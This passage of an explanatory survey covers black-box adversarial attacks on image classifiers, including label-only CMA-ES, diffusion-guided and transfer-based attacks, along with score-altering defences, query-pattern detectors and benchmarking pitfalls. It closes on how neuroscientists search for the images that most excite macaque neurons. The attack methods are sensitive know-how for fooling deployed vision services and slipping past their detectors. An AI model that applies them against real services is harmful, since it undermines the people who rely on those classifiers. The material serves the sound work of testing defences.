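The program can also search the codes of an image generator. If a code has 4,096 numbers, a full covariance matrix takes about 67 megabytes, whatever the size of the pictures. A genetic algorithm can search codes too, by mixing and mutating those of the best pictures. The XDream system does this to find the images that most excite a neuron.

A generator also keeps the search among pictures that look fairly natural. Without a generator or a perturbation budget, the search can end in a picture that people can't recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. They used evolutionary algorithms or gradients to produce images that people could not recognise but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, such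 as white-noise static labelled as a lion.

Unlike adversarial examples, these "fooling images" have no original picture and no label that a person would call correct. They show that a classifier can assign a class with almost complete certainty to a picture that looks nothing like its training pictures of that class. The highest-scoring image may therefore be a poor guide to how the network identifies a class in ordinary photographs.

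The generator limits the search to pictures it can make, so the search will miss the best picture for a classifier or a neuron if the generator can't make it.

### Label-only CMA-ES with fewer queries

When the classifier returns only labels, CMA-ES needs a fitness that combines the label with the distance from the original, as in the two-number example. Duwe and colleagues use this fitness in their DACES attack. They start the cloud at the original picture. At first, every candidate usually has the right label, so the ranking doesn't show where the boundary lies. The program therefore keeps the mean fixed and increases σ quickly until some candidates are mislabelled.

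The program then saves queries in three stages. Measuring distances takes no queries, so at first it queries only the closest of its 23 candidates. If that one is mislabelled, the program treats the others, which are further away, as mislabelled too. Once the closest candidate gets the right label, the program queries about the six closest in each generation. When most of those have the right label, it queries all 23. This let the attack run for 80% more generations with the same number of queries. At 23 queries per generation, 30,000 queries would cover about 1,300 generations, so 80% more would be about 2,350, at an average of 13 queries each.

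The assumption behind the first stage can be wrong. In the two-number example, the closest candidate is (2.5, 1.5), which is mislabelled. The program would query only that one and wrongly rank (3, 0.5) second. The mean would then move to (2.68, 1.26), which is still mislabelled and closer to the original than before, so here the mistake does no harm and saves five queries.

Duwe and colleagues tested the attack on 200 pictures per network with 30,000 queries each. They added up the size of the change over the whole run, so lower totals are better. The table shows the totals in thousands.

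| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average of seven ImageNet networks | Average of four CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 146 | 41 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 186 | 36 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 304 | 32 |

The new attack has the best average on ImageNet but comes third on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. CGBA does badly on ResNet-50 and very well on the vision transformer, as Khine and colleagues also found. On a graphics processor, DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet picture, a third of the time CGBA took.

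Salamati and colleagues ran CMA-ES without confidence scores in 2019, with populations of up to 20, on digits and other small pictures. Duwe and colleagues later described their own work as the first to study the original CMA-ES with labels only, because another label-only attack had used a variant that makes one new candidate at a time.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to attack a classifier. The program first converts the original picture into the partly noisy code from which the model would produce it. It then removes the noise in five steps, adjusting the code at the start and after each step. Each adjustment uses up to 120 queries, for a maximum of 720 per picture. The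 remaining steps tend to turn each adjustment into natural-looking detail.

The search uses neither a genetic algorithm nor CMA-ES. The paper tests six known score-based attacks on the codes, and gradient estimation worked best. Averaged over eleven classifiers, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 12.1% with a one-sided relative of NES, 12.6% with NES itself, 24.1% with Square Attack and 70.8% with SimBA. In pixel space, random search had usually beaten NES under an L-infinity budget, so attacks may rank differently in different search spaces.

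The attack does not limit how far the pixels may change, so these figures are not comparable with those for fixed budgets. Chen and colleagues measure image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. The altered pictures scored 59.6 and the originals 57.8, but FID does not test whether a person would still give each picture its original label. A stronger version of the attack also steers the model towards the classifier's second choice of label. It cuts accuracy to 6.1%, but it raises FID to 67.4 and, as they acknowledge, can introduce features of the competing class. A picture with enough of those features would no longer be an adversarial example, because a person might agree with the classifier's new label.

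## When can an attacker use a surrogate model instead of many queries?

The attacks described so far all search by querying the target. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker instead runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model and submits only the finished picture to the target. If the target mislabels it as well, the example has transferred. The attack works only if the surrogate is similar enough to the target.

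### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Public networks trained on ImageNet often serve as surrogates. An attacker who has no suitable network can train one on the target's own answers, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed using labels alone. Their program starts with 100 or so pictures of handwritten digits, queries the target for their labels and trains a small network on them. It then makes a new picture from each old one:

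$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right)$$

Here $F_y$ is the surrogate's score for the label *y* that the target gave, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If a pixel has the value 0.4 and raising it would lower the score, its new value is 0.3. The program gets the target's labels for the new pictures, retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400. When the researchers added random noise instead of these steps, the surrogates failed to learn.

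Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They made the adversarial examples with one fast gradient step on the surrogate and a budget of 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.2% of them. With 800 queries and a very simple surrogate (logistic regression), Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.2% and Google's 88.9%. Those 800 queries were enough for 10,000 adversarial examples, less than one query for every ten pictures, but Square Attack has to query the target again for every new picture.

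These results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers had uploaded the training digits themselves, and the services trained classifiers on them automatically. Ilyas and colleagues point out in their paper on limited queries that Google's Cloud Vision differs because Google trained it on large amounts of its own data.

The surrogate did not need to be accurate. One that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad labelled only 67.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 81.2% for one that started from standard digits, but the trackpad surrogate's adversarial examples still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues say the surrogate's architecture had limited impact, although the success rate of the adversarial examples ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures in one of their tests.

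### The cosine between two gradients

Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient at the original picture and *g* the target's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the picture a distance ε along $\hat g$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by $\varepsilon\, \hat g \cdot g / \|\hat g\|$. An attacker who knew *g* could raise it by $\varepsilon \|g\|$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide one by the other:

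$$\frac{\text{rise using the surrogate's gradient}}{\text{rise using the target's gradient}} = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\, \|g\|} = \cos(\hat g, g)$$

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the L2 budget is 1, so a white-box attack raises the loss by 5. A surrogate gradient of (4, 3) moves the picture by (0.8, 0.6) and raises the loss by 4.8, or 96% as much. A surrogate gradient of (1, 0) raises it 60% as much, and (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the target's gradient, doesn't raise it at all. Under an L-infinity budget, the step depends only on the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so partly correct signs still raise the loss, as with gradients estimated from queries.

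Demontis and colleagues tested how the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients relates to transfer, using classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 pictures and the surrogates on 5,900 others. The better the two gradients aligned, the closer the transfer attack came to causing as many errors as the white-box attack. Attacks on simple surrogates transferred best on average, and did about as well when the surrogates were trained on a fifth as many pictures. A complex surrogate has a more irregular loss, so an attack on it can stop at a local peak that the target's loss does not have.

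Attacks made with the surrogates also fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradient. One tree had a rule that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer.

The rise in loss depends on the length of the target's gradient as well as the cosine, so the cosine alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. An attacker also cannot measure the cosine without knowing that gradient.

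### Why ImageNet attacks transfer despite small cosines

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks on 100 pictures. Gradients from different networks were almost orthogonal, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. Yet when they made untargeted adversarial examples on one network, the others mislabelled 61% to 95% of them.

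These cosines are small but well above chance. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 picture typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. With 50 queries, the NES estimate has a cosine of about 0.013, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.02 gives a better direction without any queries.

The changes to the pictures were also large, with a root mean square of about 23 out of 255 per number, or an L2 size of about 35. A change of that size whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.02 moves the picture 0.7 along that gradient. HopSkipJump's total perturbation on a ResNet-50 had a median L2 size of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, so 0.7 in the right direction could plausibly be enough to fool the target. The comparison is rough because the loss is far from linear over a change as large as 35.

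Smaller changes transferred badly. When Liu and colleagues reduced them to between 1.2 and 1.6 steps per number, the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the pictures correctly. But size alone does not explain the transfer, because the networks still labelled 67% to 86% of pictures correctly under random noise of about 24 steps.

Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between networks partly because the networks have similar decision boundaries. For a photograph of an anemone fish, they mapped each network's labels on a plane through the picture, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The boundaries of the correct label lay close together in all five networks. Inside this region, VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels that the other networks lacked. A small perturbation that moves the picture into such a hole fools only the network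 that has the hole. The map covers one plane through one picture, so it is weak evidence about pictures in general.

### Shared features

Networks may have similar boundaries because they learn the same patterns from their training pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many of these patterns are "non-robust features". Such a feature helps predict the label of an ordinary photograph, but a change that people hardly notice can make it indicate the wrong label. If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, the same change can mislead both.

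To test whether such features exist, researchers slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

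In another version, they replaced each class label with a fixed different one, so that every cat, for example, was labeled "dog". The visible content of the pictures now consistently matched the wrong label, but the network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues then trained five architectures on a set of this kind that they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. This fits the theory, though five is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. Shared features may therefore explain transfer without explaining every adversarial example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*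 (2021) argues that non-robust features are related to features people can recognise, and uses this relationship to make targeted examples that transfer.

Shared features could produce both similar boundaries and aligned gradients, so the three explanations are compatible. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories of transfer and criticise the experiments behind them, many of which used large budgets, small images or undefended networks.

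### Targeted transfer, ensembles and image augmentation

An untargeted adversarial example can produce any wrong label, but a targeted one has to produce a particular label out of 1,000. Networks fooled by the same image often give it different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues made adversarial images by taking single gradient steps on VGG-16, two networks that both mislabelled an image gave it the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time.

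They got much better results by attacking several surrogates together, which is called an ensemble. For a target class *t*, the attack minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(t \mid x)$$

where $p_i(t \mid x)$ is the probability that surrogate *i* gives to *t*, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The table shows how often examples made on one surrogate, or on the four other networks together, fooled each target.

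| Target | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The targeted ensemble attack made larger changes than the single-surrogate attack (about 30 steps per number instead of 23), but this does not explain its higher success rate. Targeted examples from a single surrogate succeeded at most 5% of the time even with changes of about 31 steps. The three ResNets may have been easier targets because two of the four surrogates shared their design.

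A small calculation shows why several surrogates help. Suppose four gradients of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.03 with the target's gradient and with one another. Their sum has a cosine of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.03}{\sqrt{4 + 12 \times 0.03}} \approx 0.057$$

with the target's gradient, nearly twice that of a single surrogate. The parts that agree with the target add up fully, while the parts peculiar to each network point in different directions and add up more slowly.

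An attacker can use image augmentation to seek a similar effect with a single surrogate. The program computes gradients on shifted, resized or otherwise altered copies of the picture, or mixes in other photographs. The perturbation must then work on many versions of the picture, so it depends less on one network's peculiarities. Suya and colleagues compare this to augmenting training data, which helps a network generalise to new pictures.

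Liu and colleagues also submitted their examples to Clarifai, whose model and training data they did not know. Of 100 targeted examples made with an ensemble of surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one, and 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. For a pug altered so that the surrogates would label it "sea lion", Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean". Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge which ones were close. NES reached the exact target class far more reliably on Inception-v3, but needed thousands of queries per picture.

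### Hybrid attacks

A hybrid attack combines a surrogate with queries to the target, and the surrogate can provide the starting point. Suppose a transfer attack lowers the cat's margin on the target from 2 to 0.3. The label is still "cat", so the transfer has failed, but a random search that starts from this picture only has to remove the remaining 0.3. A label-only attack can start from an example that transfers, since it is already mislabelled and fairly close to the original.

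The surrogate can also suggest search directions. Instead of measuring the target's loss along a random direction, the program measures it along the surrogate's gradient, which also takes two queries. If the loss falls, it moves the opposite way. As shown earlier, *q* random directions capture an expected share *q*/*d* of the gradient's squared length. One direction with a cosine of *c* captures *c*², so it is worth

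$$q = c^2 d$$

random directions. For a 224 by 224 picture and a cosine of 0.04, this is about 241 directions, so two queries do the work of 482. With a cosine of 0.01, they do the work of 30. If the cosine is no better than chance, there is no saving.

These figures apply to a single step. The saving over a whole attack is probably smaller, because the surrogate may give nearly the same direction each time, while new random directions cover other parts of the target's gradient. A program can also measure some random directions at each step, so a useless surrogate wastes only two queries.

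Other hybrid attacks use the target's responses to adjust the surrogates. Djilani and colleagues describe BASES, which changes the weights in an ensemble of surrogates after each response. With ten surrogates, the search has ten dimensions instead of 150,528. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator, then uses queries to search the generator's codes.

Searching over weights helps little if none of the surrogates resembles the target. Djilani and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255. Against the most robust targets, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of pictures with standard surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones. Averaged over several attacks and targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points.

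Suya and colleagues report that success can also fall sharply when the surrogate's training data do not overlap heavily with the target's. They found that most research on transfer assumes complete overlap, although a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's. All five networks in the table above were trained on ImageNet, so the Clarifai test is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

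## How well do the attacks work against defended classifiers, and can the comparisons be trusted?

Most of the results so far are for undefended classifiers. When an attack fails against a defended classifier, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one that exists.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 100 is a simple way to cause it. The cat picture's scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every picture, so every adversarial example still works and a label-only attack would run exactly as before. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

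Defences that use rounding or randomness instead make the loss flat or jagged over small distances. SPSA, a method related to NES, can often still estimate the loss's overall slope because it compares the loss at two points some distance apart. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks of this kind to cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. These defences had looked robust because earlier tests had relied on gradients.

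In the same year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking. Adversarial training was among those that did not. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Their attacks mostly replaced the missing gradients with usable approximations, so gradient-free search is only one way to expose masking.

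Anyone who has a classifier's weights can also run every black-box attack on it, so the best white-box attack should succeed at least as often as the best black-box attack. If Square Attack fools a classifier more often than PGD does, PGD's gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack, a standard test that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, includes this check. It combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences.

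### Adversarially trained networks

Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on networks from this leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table shows how often some of the attacks changed the label. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s have the same architecture, while Swin-L is a much larger transformer that also had extensive data augmentation and pretraining.

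| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | Surrogates and scores | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Surrogates and scores | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | Not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |

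(The paper gives a figure of 79% for Square Attack with two different budgets, so the table shows only a lower limit for the ordinary network.)

Adversarial training stopped most of these attacks. There is no sign of gradient masking, because AutoAttack did better than every black-box attack. Square Attack changed the label of only about a third as many pictures as AutoAttack, so a developer who tested the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with Square Attack alone would miss most of its weaknesses.

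The ranking of the attacks also changed. SignFlip was one of the two weakest attacks on the ordinary network, but it came second among the black-box attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. In this test, TREMBA and BASES used only ordinary networks as surrogates. Robust surrogates help against robust targets, but they lowered the success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may therefore choose the wrong surrogates.

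Defences that did well against AutoAttack usually resisted black-box attacks well too. One exception was the defence ranked second on the leaderboard, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, probably because the attacks' surrogate models resembled its ordinary network.

### Defences that change the reported scores

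Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Several defences published in 2026 instead change only the scores the classifier reports. They keep the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same, but the confidence scores become less reliable.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the raw scores by a new random positive number for each query. Suppose the factor is 0.5 for the cat picture, whose true probability of "cat" is 84%. Its scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reported probability is 63%. The attacker then finds a better picture, with raw scores of 2.5, 1 and 0 and a true probability of 77%. If the factor for this query is 2, the reported probability is 95%, so random search rejects the better picture.

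In their main tests, they drew the factor from a range of either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 100% to 59.6% with the narrower range and to 48.5% with the wider one. Successful attacks against the wider range took only 14 queries on average. The defence seems to keep the search from making progress, but it cannot stop an attack that succeeds with its first few random changes.

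To measure the harm to users, Dashtbani and colleagues used the expected calibration error, the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and 0.045 with the wider one. The increase is small, but 0.045 is also the classifier's error rate, so it would have the same calibration error if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. With factors of up to 1,000, its reported confidence is nearly always close to 100%. An ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 0.24.

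The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues changes the margin between the top two scores according to a fixed rule. It divides the possible margins into intervals, each 6 wide in the main tests, and cuts each interval into narrow strips. For a true margin *M* between 0 and 6, alternate strips report

$$1.8 + 0.7M \quad \text{or} \quad 1.8 - 0.3M$$

With the first formula, the reported margin falls as the true one falls. With the second, it rises. The cat picture has a true margin of 2, and a random search might continue like this:

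| True margin | Formula | Reported margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | First | 3.20 | Starting picture |
| 1.9 | Second | 1.23 | Accept |
| 1.5 | First | 2.85 | Reject |
| 1.4 | Second | 1.38 | Reject |
| 0.5 | First | 2.15 | Reject |

After the first accepted step, every picture with a true margin between 0 and 1.9 appears worse than the current one. The search can succeed only if a single change takes the true margin below zero, changing the label. Honest users also see altered scores. The reported margin of 3.20 raises the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 95%.

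The third defence, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, computes misleading scores. The defender has the weights, so it can compute the true gradient's direction. For each query, the program solves an optimisation problem to find scores that keep the label and stay fairly close to the true ones, but imply a different gradient.

If the false gradient is at an angle θ to the true one, random search misjudges whether a small random step helps with probability θ/180°. On ten ImageNet pictures, the average angles ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees. Many were near 50 degrees, where the search would misjudge about 28% of steps. But a direction 50 degrees from the true gradient still has a cosine of 0.64 with it, far higher than that of an NES estimate from 50 queries, so the angles alone probably do not explain how well the defence works.

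This defence changes the scores more than competing defences do. The absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling. That 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 set in the program, perhaps because the program rescales the scores afterwards. The defence also has to compute gradients and solve the optimisation problem for every query. On ImageNet, the researchers saved time by optimising only 20 of the 1,000 scores.

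The table gives Square Attack's success rate in each paper's own tests on ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

| Defence | Classifier | Query limit | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random logit scaling, factors up to 10 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.6% |
| Dashed line | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Gradient confusion | Vision transformer | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |

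These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the classifiers and query limits differ. However, the gradient confusion paper compared two of them directly. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of pictures against gradient confusion and 47.3% against random logit scaling.

Some of these defences are less effective against attackers who know how they work. With the dashed line defence, for example, WideResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 60.9% in the worst case tested.

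None of the three defences removes any adversarial examples, because they leave the decision boundary unchanged. They resemble gradient masking in this respect, but hide information from black-box attackers instead of white-box ones. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not affect label-only attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues say the same of theirs, but argue that label-only attacks need far more queries. This is true on average, but newer label-only attacks such as ADBA-md have narrowed the gap.

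### Looking for runs of similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in its record of queries, because most query-based attacks, including label-only ones, send long runs of nearly identical pictures. An early detector compares each account's queries with one another, which an attacker can avoid by using several accounts. A later detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints of each picture with those of all earlier queries, whoever sent them.

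Honest users sometimes send similar pictures too, such as stills from a fixed security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. Once the program has found at least 15 similar pictures, it tracks the probability of the first picture's label across all of them. In an attack, each picture depends on earlier responses, so this probability tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for camera stills to vary without such a pattern. The program raises the alarm if a statistical test finds correlation between successive values.

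The detector's test set contained 5,000 ordinary pictures, 2,000 camera stills and the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks. The test was repeated for five kinds of attack, and the table shows averages over the five.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
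| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. In a separate test, the new detector raised no alarms on 100 runs of successive stills. Real footage may be harder, since a person walking slowly into view would presumably also make the probabilities drift.

These figures make it difficult to judge how much false alarms would affect honest users. The paper defines the false-alarm rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Under the first definition, a rate of 6% would mean 60,000 false alarms per million harmless queries, although a service that receives fewer near-identical pictures should have fewer false alarms.

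The detector needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough to stop HopSkipJump, which needs thousands, but often too late for Square Attack, which may need only a dozen or so against an undefended network. It also cannot detect a transfer attack that submits only one picture.

### Can the comparisons between attacks be trusted?

An attacker who sees more information should do at least as well as one who sees less, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. Suya and colleagues found that this does not always hold for published attacks. They adapted Square Attack to a service that reports only its top label and that label's score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each. Their version clearly beat the earlier attack for this setting, a form of NES, as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which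 uses only the label, did better than both over most of the query range.

The top score may still be useful. Researchers have spent far more effort on label-only attacks than on attacks that use the top few scores, and the newer methods don't yet make good use of the score. A comparison between two levels of access may therefore reflect how well developed the methods are more than how much the extra information is worth.

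Comparisons can also be unfair when one attack has resources the other lacks. The ODS-RGF attack uses surrogate models, and its original paper reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first ran a transfer attack, then used Square Attack only on the pictures for which the transfer attack had failed.

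| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With the same surrogates, the simple combination needed about a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Its advantage may be smaller when the surrogates resemble the target less closely.

Transfer attacks raise a different problem, because nearly all their computation runs on the attacker's own machine. Researchers usually compare them after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about how long an attack takes and would keep running it as long as it improved. They ran 11 attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images and recorded the success rate after every step.

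The MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM over the same number of steps, but better in the same amount of time, because its steps took about half as long. Its success rate in targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 rose from under 20% after 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. An attacker who compared the methods only at 40 steps would have rejected one of the better options.

Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, whereas other researchers can reproduce a fixed number of steps exactly. More time also does not always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rate peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot detect this peak and may run the attack for too long. Reporting the success rate over a range of both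 steps and times would avoid relying on a single stopping point.

The perturbation budget can also change how attacks rank. In 2020, Giuseppe Ughi, Vinayak Abrol and Jared Tanner compared four existing gradient-free attacks with a new one they built on BOBYQA, a general-purpose solver that fits a curved surface to the values it has observed and uses it to choose the next point. In targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget, methods that searched only the corners of the allowed cube worked particularly well on undefended networks, but the BOBYQA attack did better when the budget was especially small. Purpose-built attacks therefore don't always beat methods based on general solvers, and either kind could do better in a test that uses only one budget.

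### Do real attackers use these methods?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues have questioned whether such comparisons matter much outside research. According to Suya and colleagues' summary of their argument, real attackers prefer methods that are effective, easy to automate and take little effort overall. The phishing pages described earlier fit this view, since their makers apparently used no optimisation.

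Perturbation budgets also matter less to such attackers. A phishing page has to convince its victim, but nobody compares it with an original picture, so its maker can change a logo in plainly visible ways. The attacks in this literature must usually keep each pixel value within a few steps of the original.

Suya and colleagues accept much of this argument and use it to support measuring time instead of steps. Attackers who prefer cheap methods might still use query attacks, since some are now cheap and easy to automate. At Clarifai's 2018 price, an average run of Square Attack against Inception-v3 would cost about 47 cents. But that figure is for an undefended classifier that reports all its scores, and a low price isn't evidence that anyone outside research has used the attack.

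Gradient-free attacks are useful for testing defences even if no attacker uses one. The defences that Uesato and colleagues broke had been vulnerable to adversarial examples all along, so anyone relying on the published results would have overestimated their protection. For this purpose, an attack only needs to find weaknesses that other tests miss. To estimate the risk to a particular service, its operator would also need to know what attackers can see, how many queries they can make and whether an easier method would work just as well.

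## How do neuroscientists find the image that a neuron responds to most strongly?

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the brain's visual areas, most neurons fire faster for some images than for others, and the image that makes a neuron fire fastest is a clue to its role in vision. To look for that image, neuroscientists place fine electrodes in an animal's brain, usually a macaque monkey's, and count spikes while the animal watches a screen. Like a score-based attacker, they can choose an image and get a number back.

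Most of this work concerns three areas of the macaque brain. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in the primary visual cortex, or V1. V4 is an intermediate area, and inferotemporal cortex, or IT, comes later. Some IT neurons respond to complex things such as faces. The part of IT closest to V4 is called posterior inferotemporal cortex, or PIT.

### Why hand-picked images are a weak test

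Researchers have traditionally chosen the test images themselves, based on a hypothesis about what a brain area encodes. This is how they found neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, motion in one direction, curves, hands and faces. But they could only find preferences they had thought to test. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3,010 possible versions even if each pixel can only be black or white.

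Testing more photographs increases the strongest response found, but only slowly. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) measured this on the artificial neurons, or units, of image classifiers, because a program can show a unit 1.4 million photographs, far too many to show an animal. The strongest response grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 increased it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In later layers, photographs from only ten categories produced a weaker maximum response than the same number drawn from all 1,000 categories. A neuroscientist who tests only faces, houses and tools restricts the search in a similar way.

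A strong response to a photograph also doesn't show which part of it the neuron responds to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The three may share a local pattern that a person looking at whole objects doesn't notice.

Researchers can also start without a hypothesis. They show random noise and average the noise patterns, weighting each by the number of spikes that followed it. This resembles the NES estimate without opposite pairs. According to Ponce and colleagues, this method has not been useful in higher visual areas because it cannot capture non-linear responses. For example, if a neuron responds equally to a white bar on black and a black bar on white, the two patterns cancel and the average is plain grey.

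### Why no gradient is available

To use backpropagation on a neuron in IT, researchers would need the strengths of the connections that lead to it from the eye through several areas of the brain. Nobody can measure all of these in a living animal, and the electrode records only the neuron's spikes.

Finite differences can be computed without the weights, but they require precise measurements, and a neuron's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next. Researchers often model the number of spikes as a Poisson variable, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A neuron that fires 20 spikes on average for an image therefore typically varies by about 4.5. Suppose that changing one pixel value would raise the average by 0.01 spikes. To measure this difference with a standard error of 0.01 spikes, a researcher would have to show each version of the image about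 400,000 times. Showing both versions that often, at four images a second, would take about 56 hours for one pixel value.

### Evolved shapes

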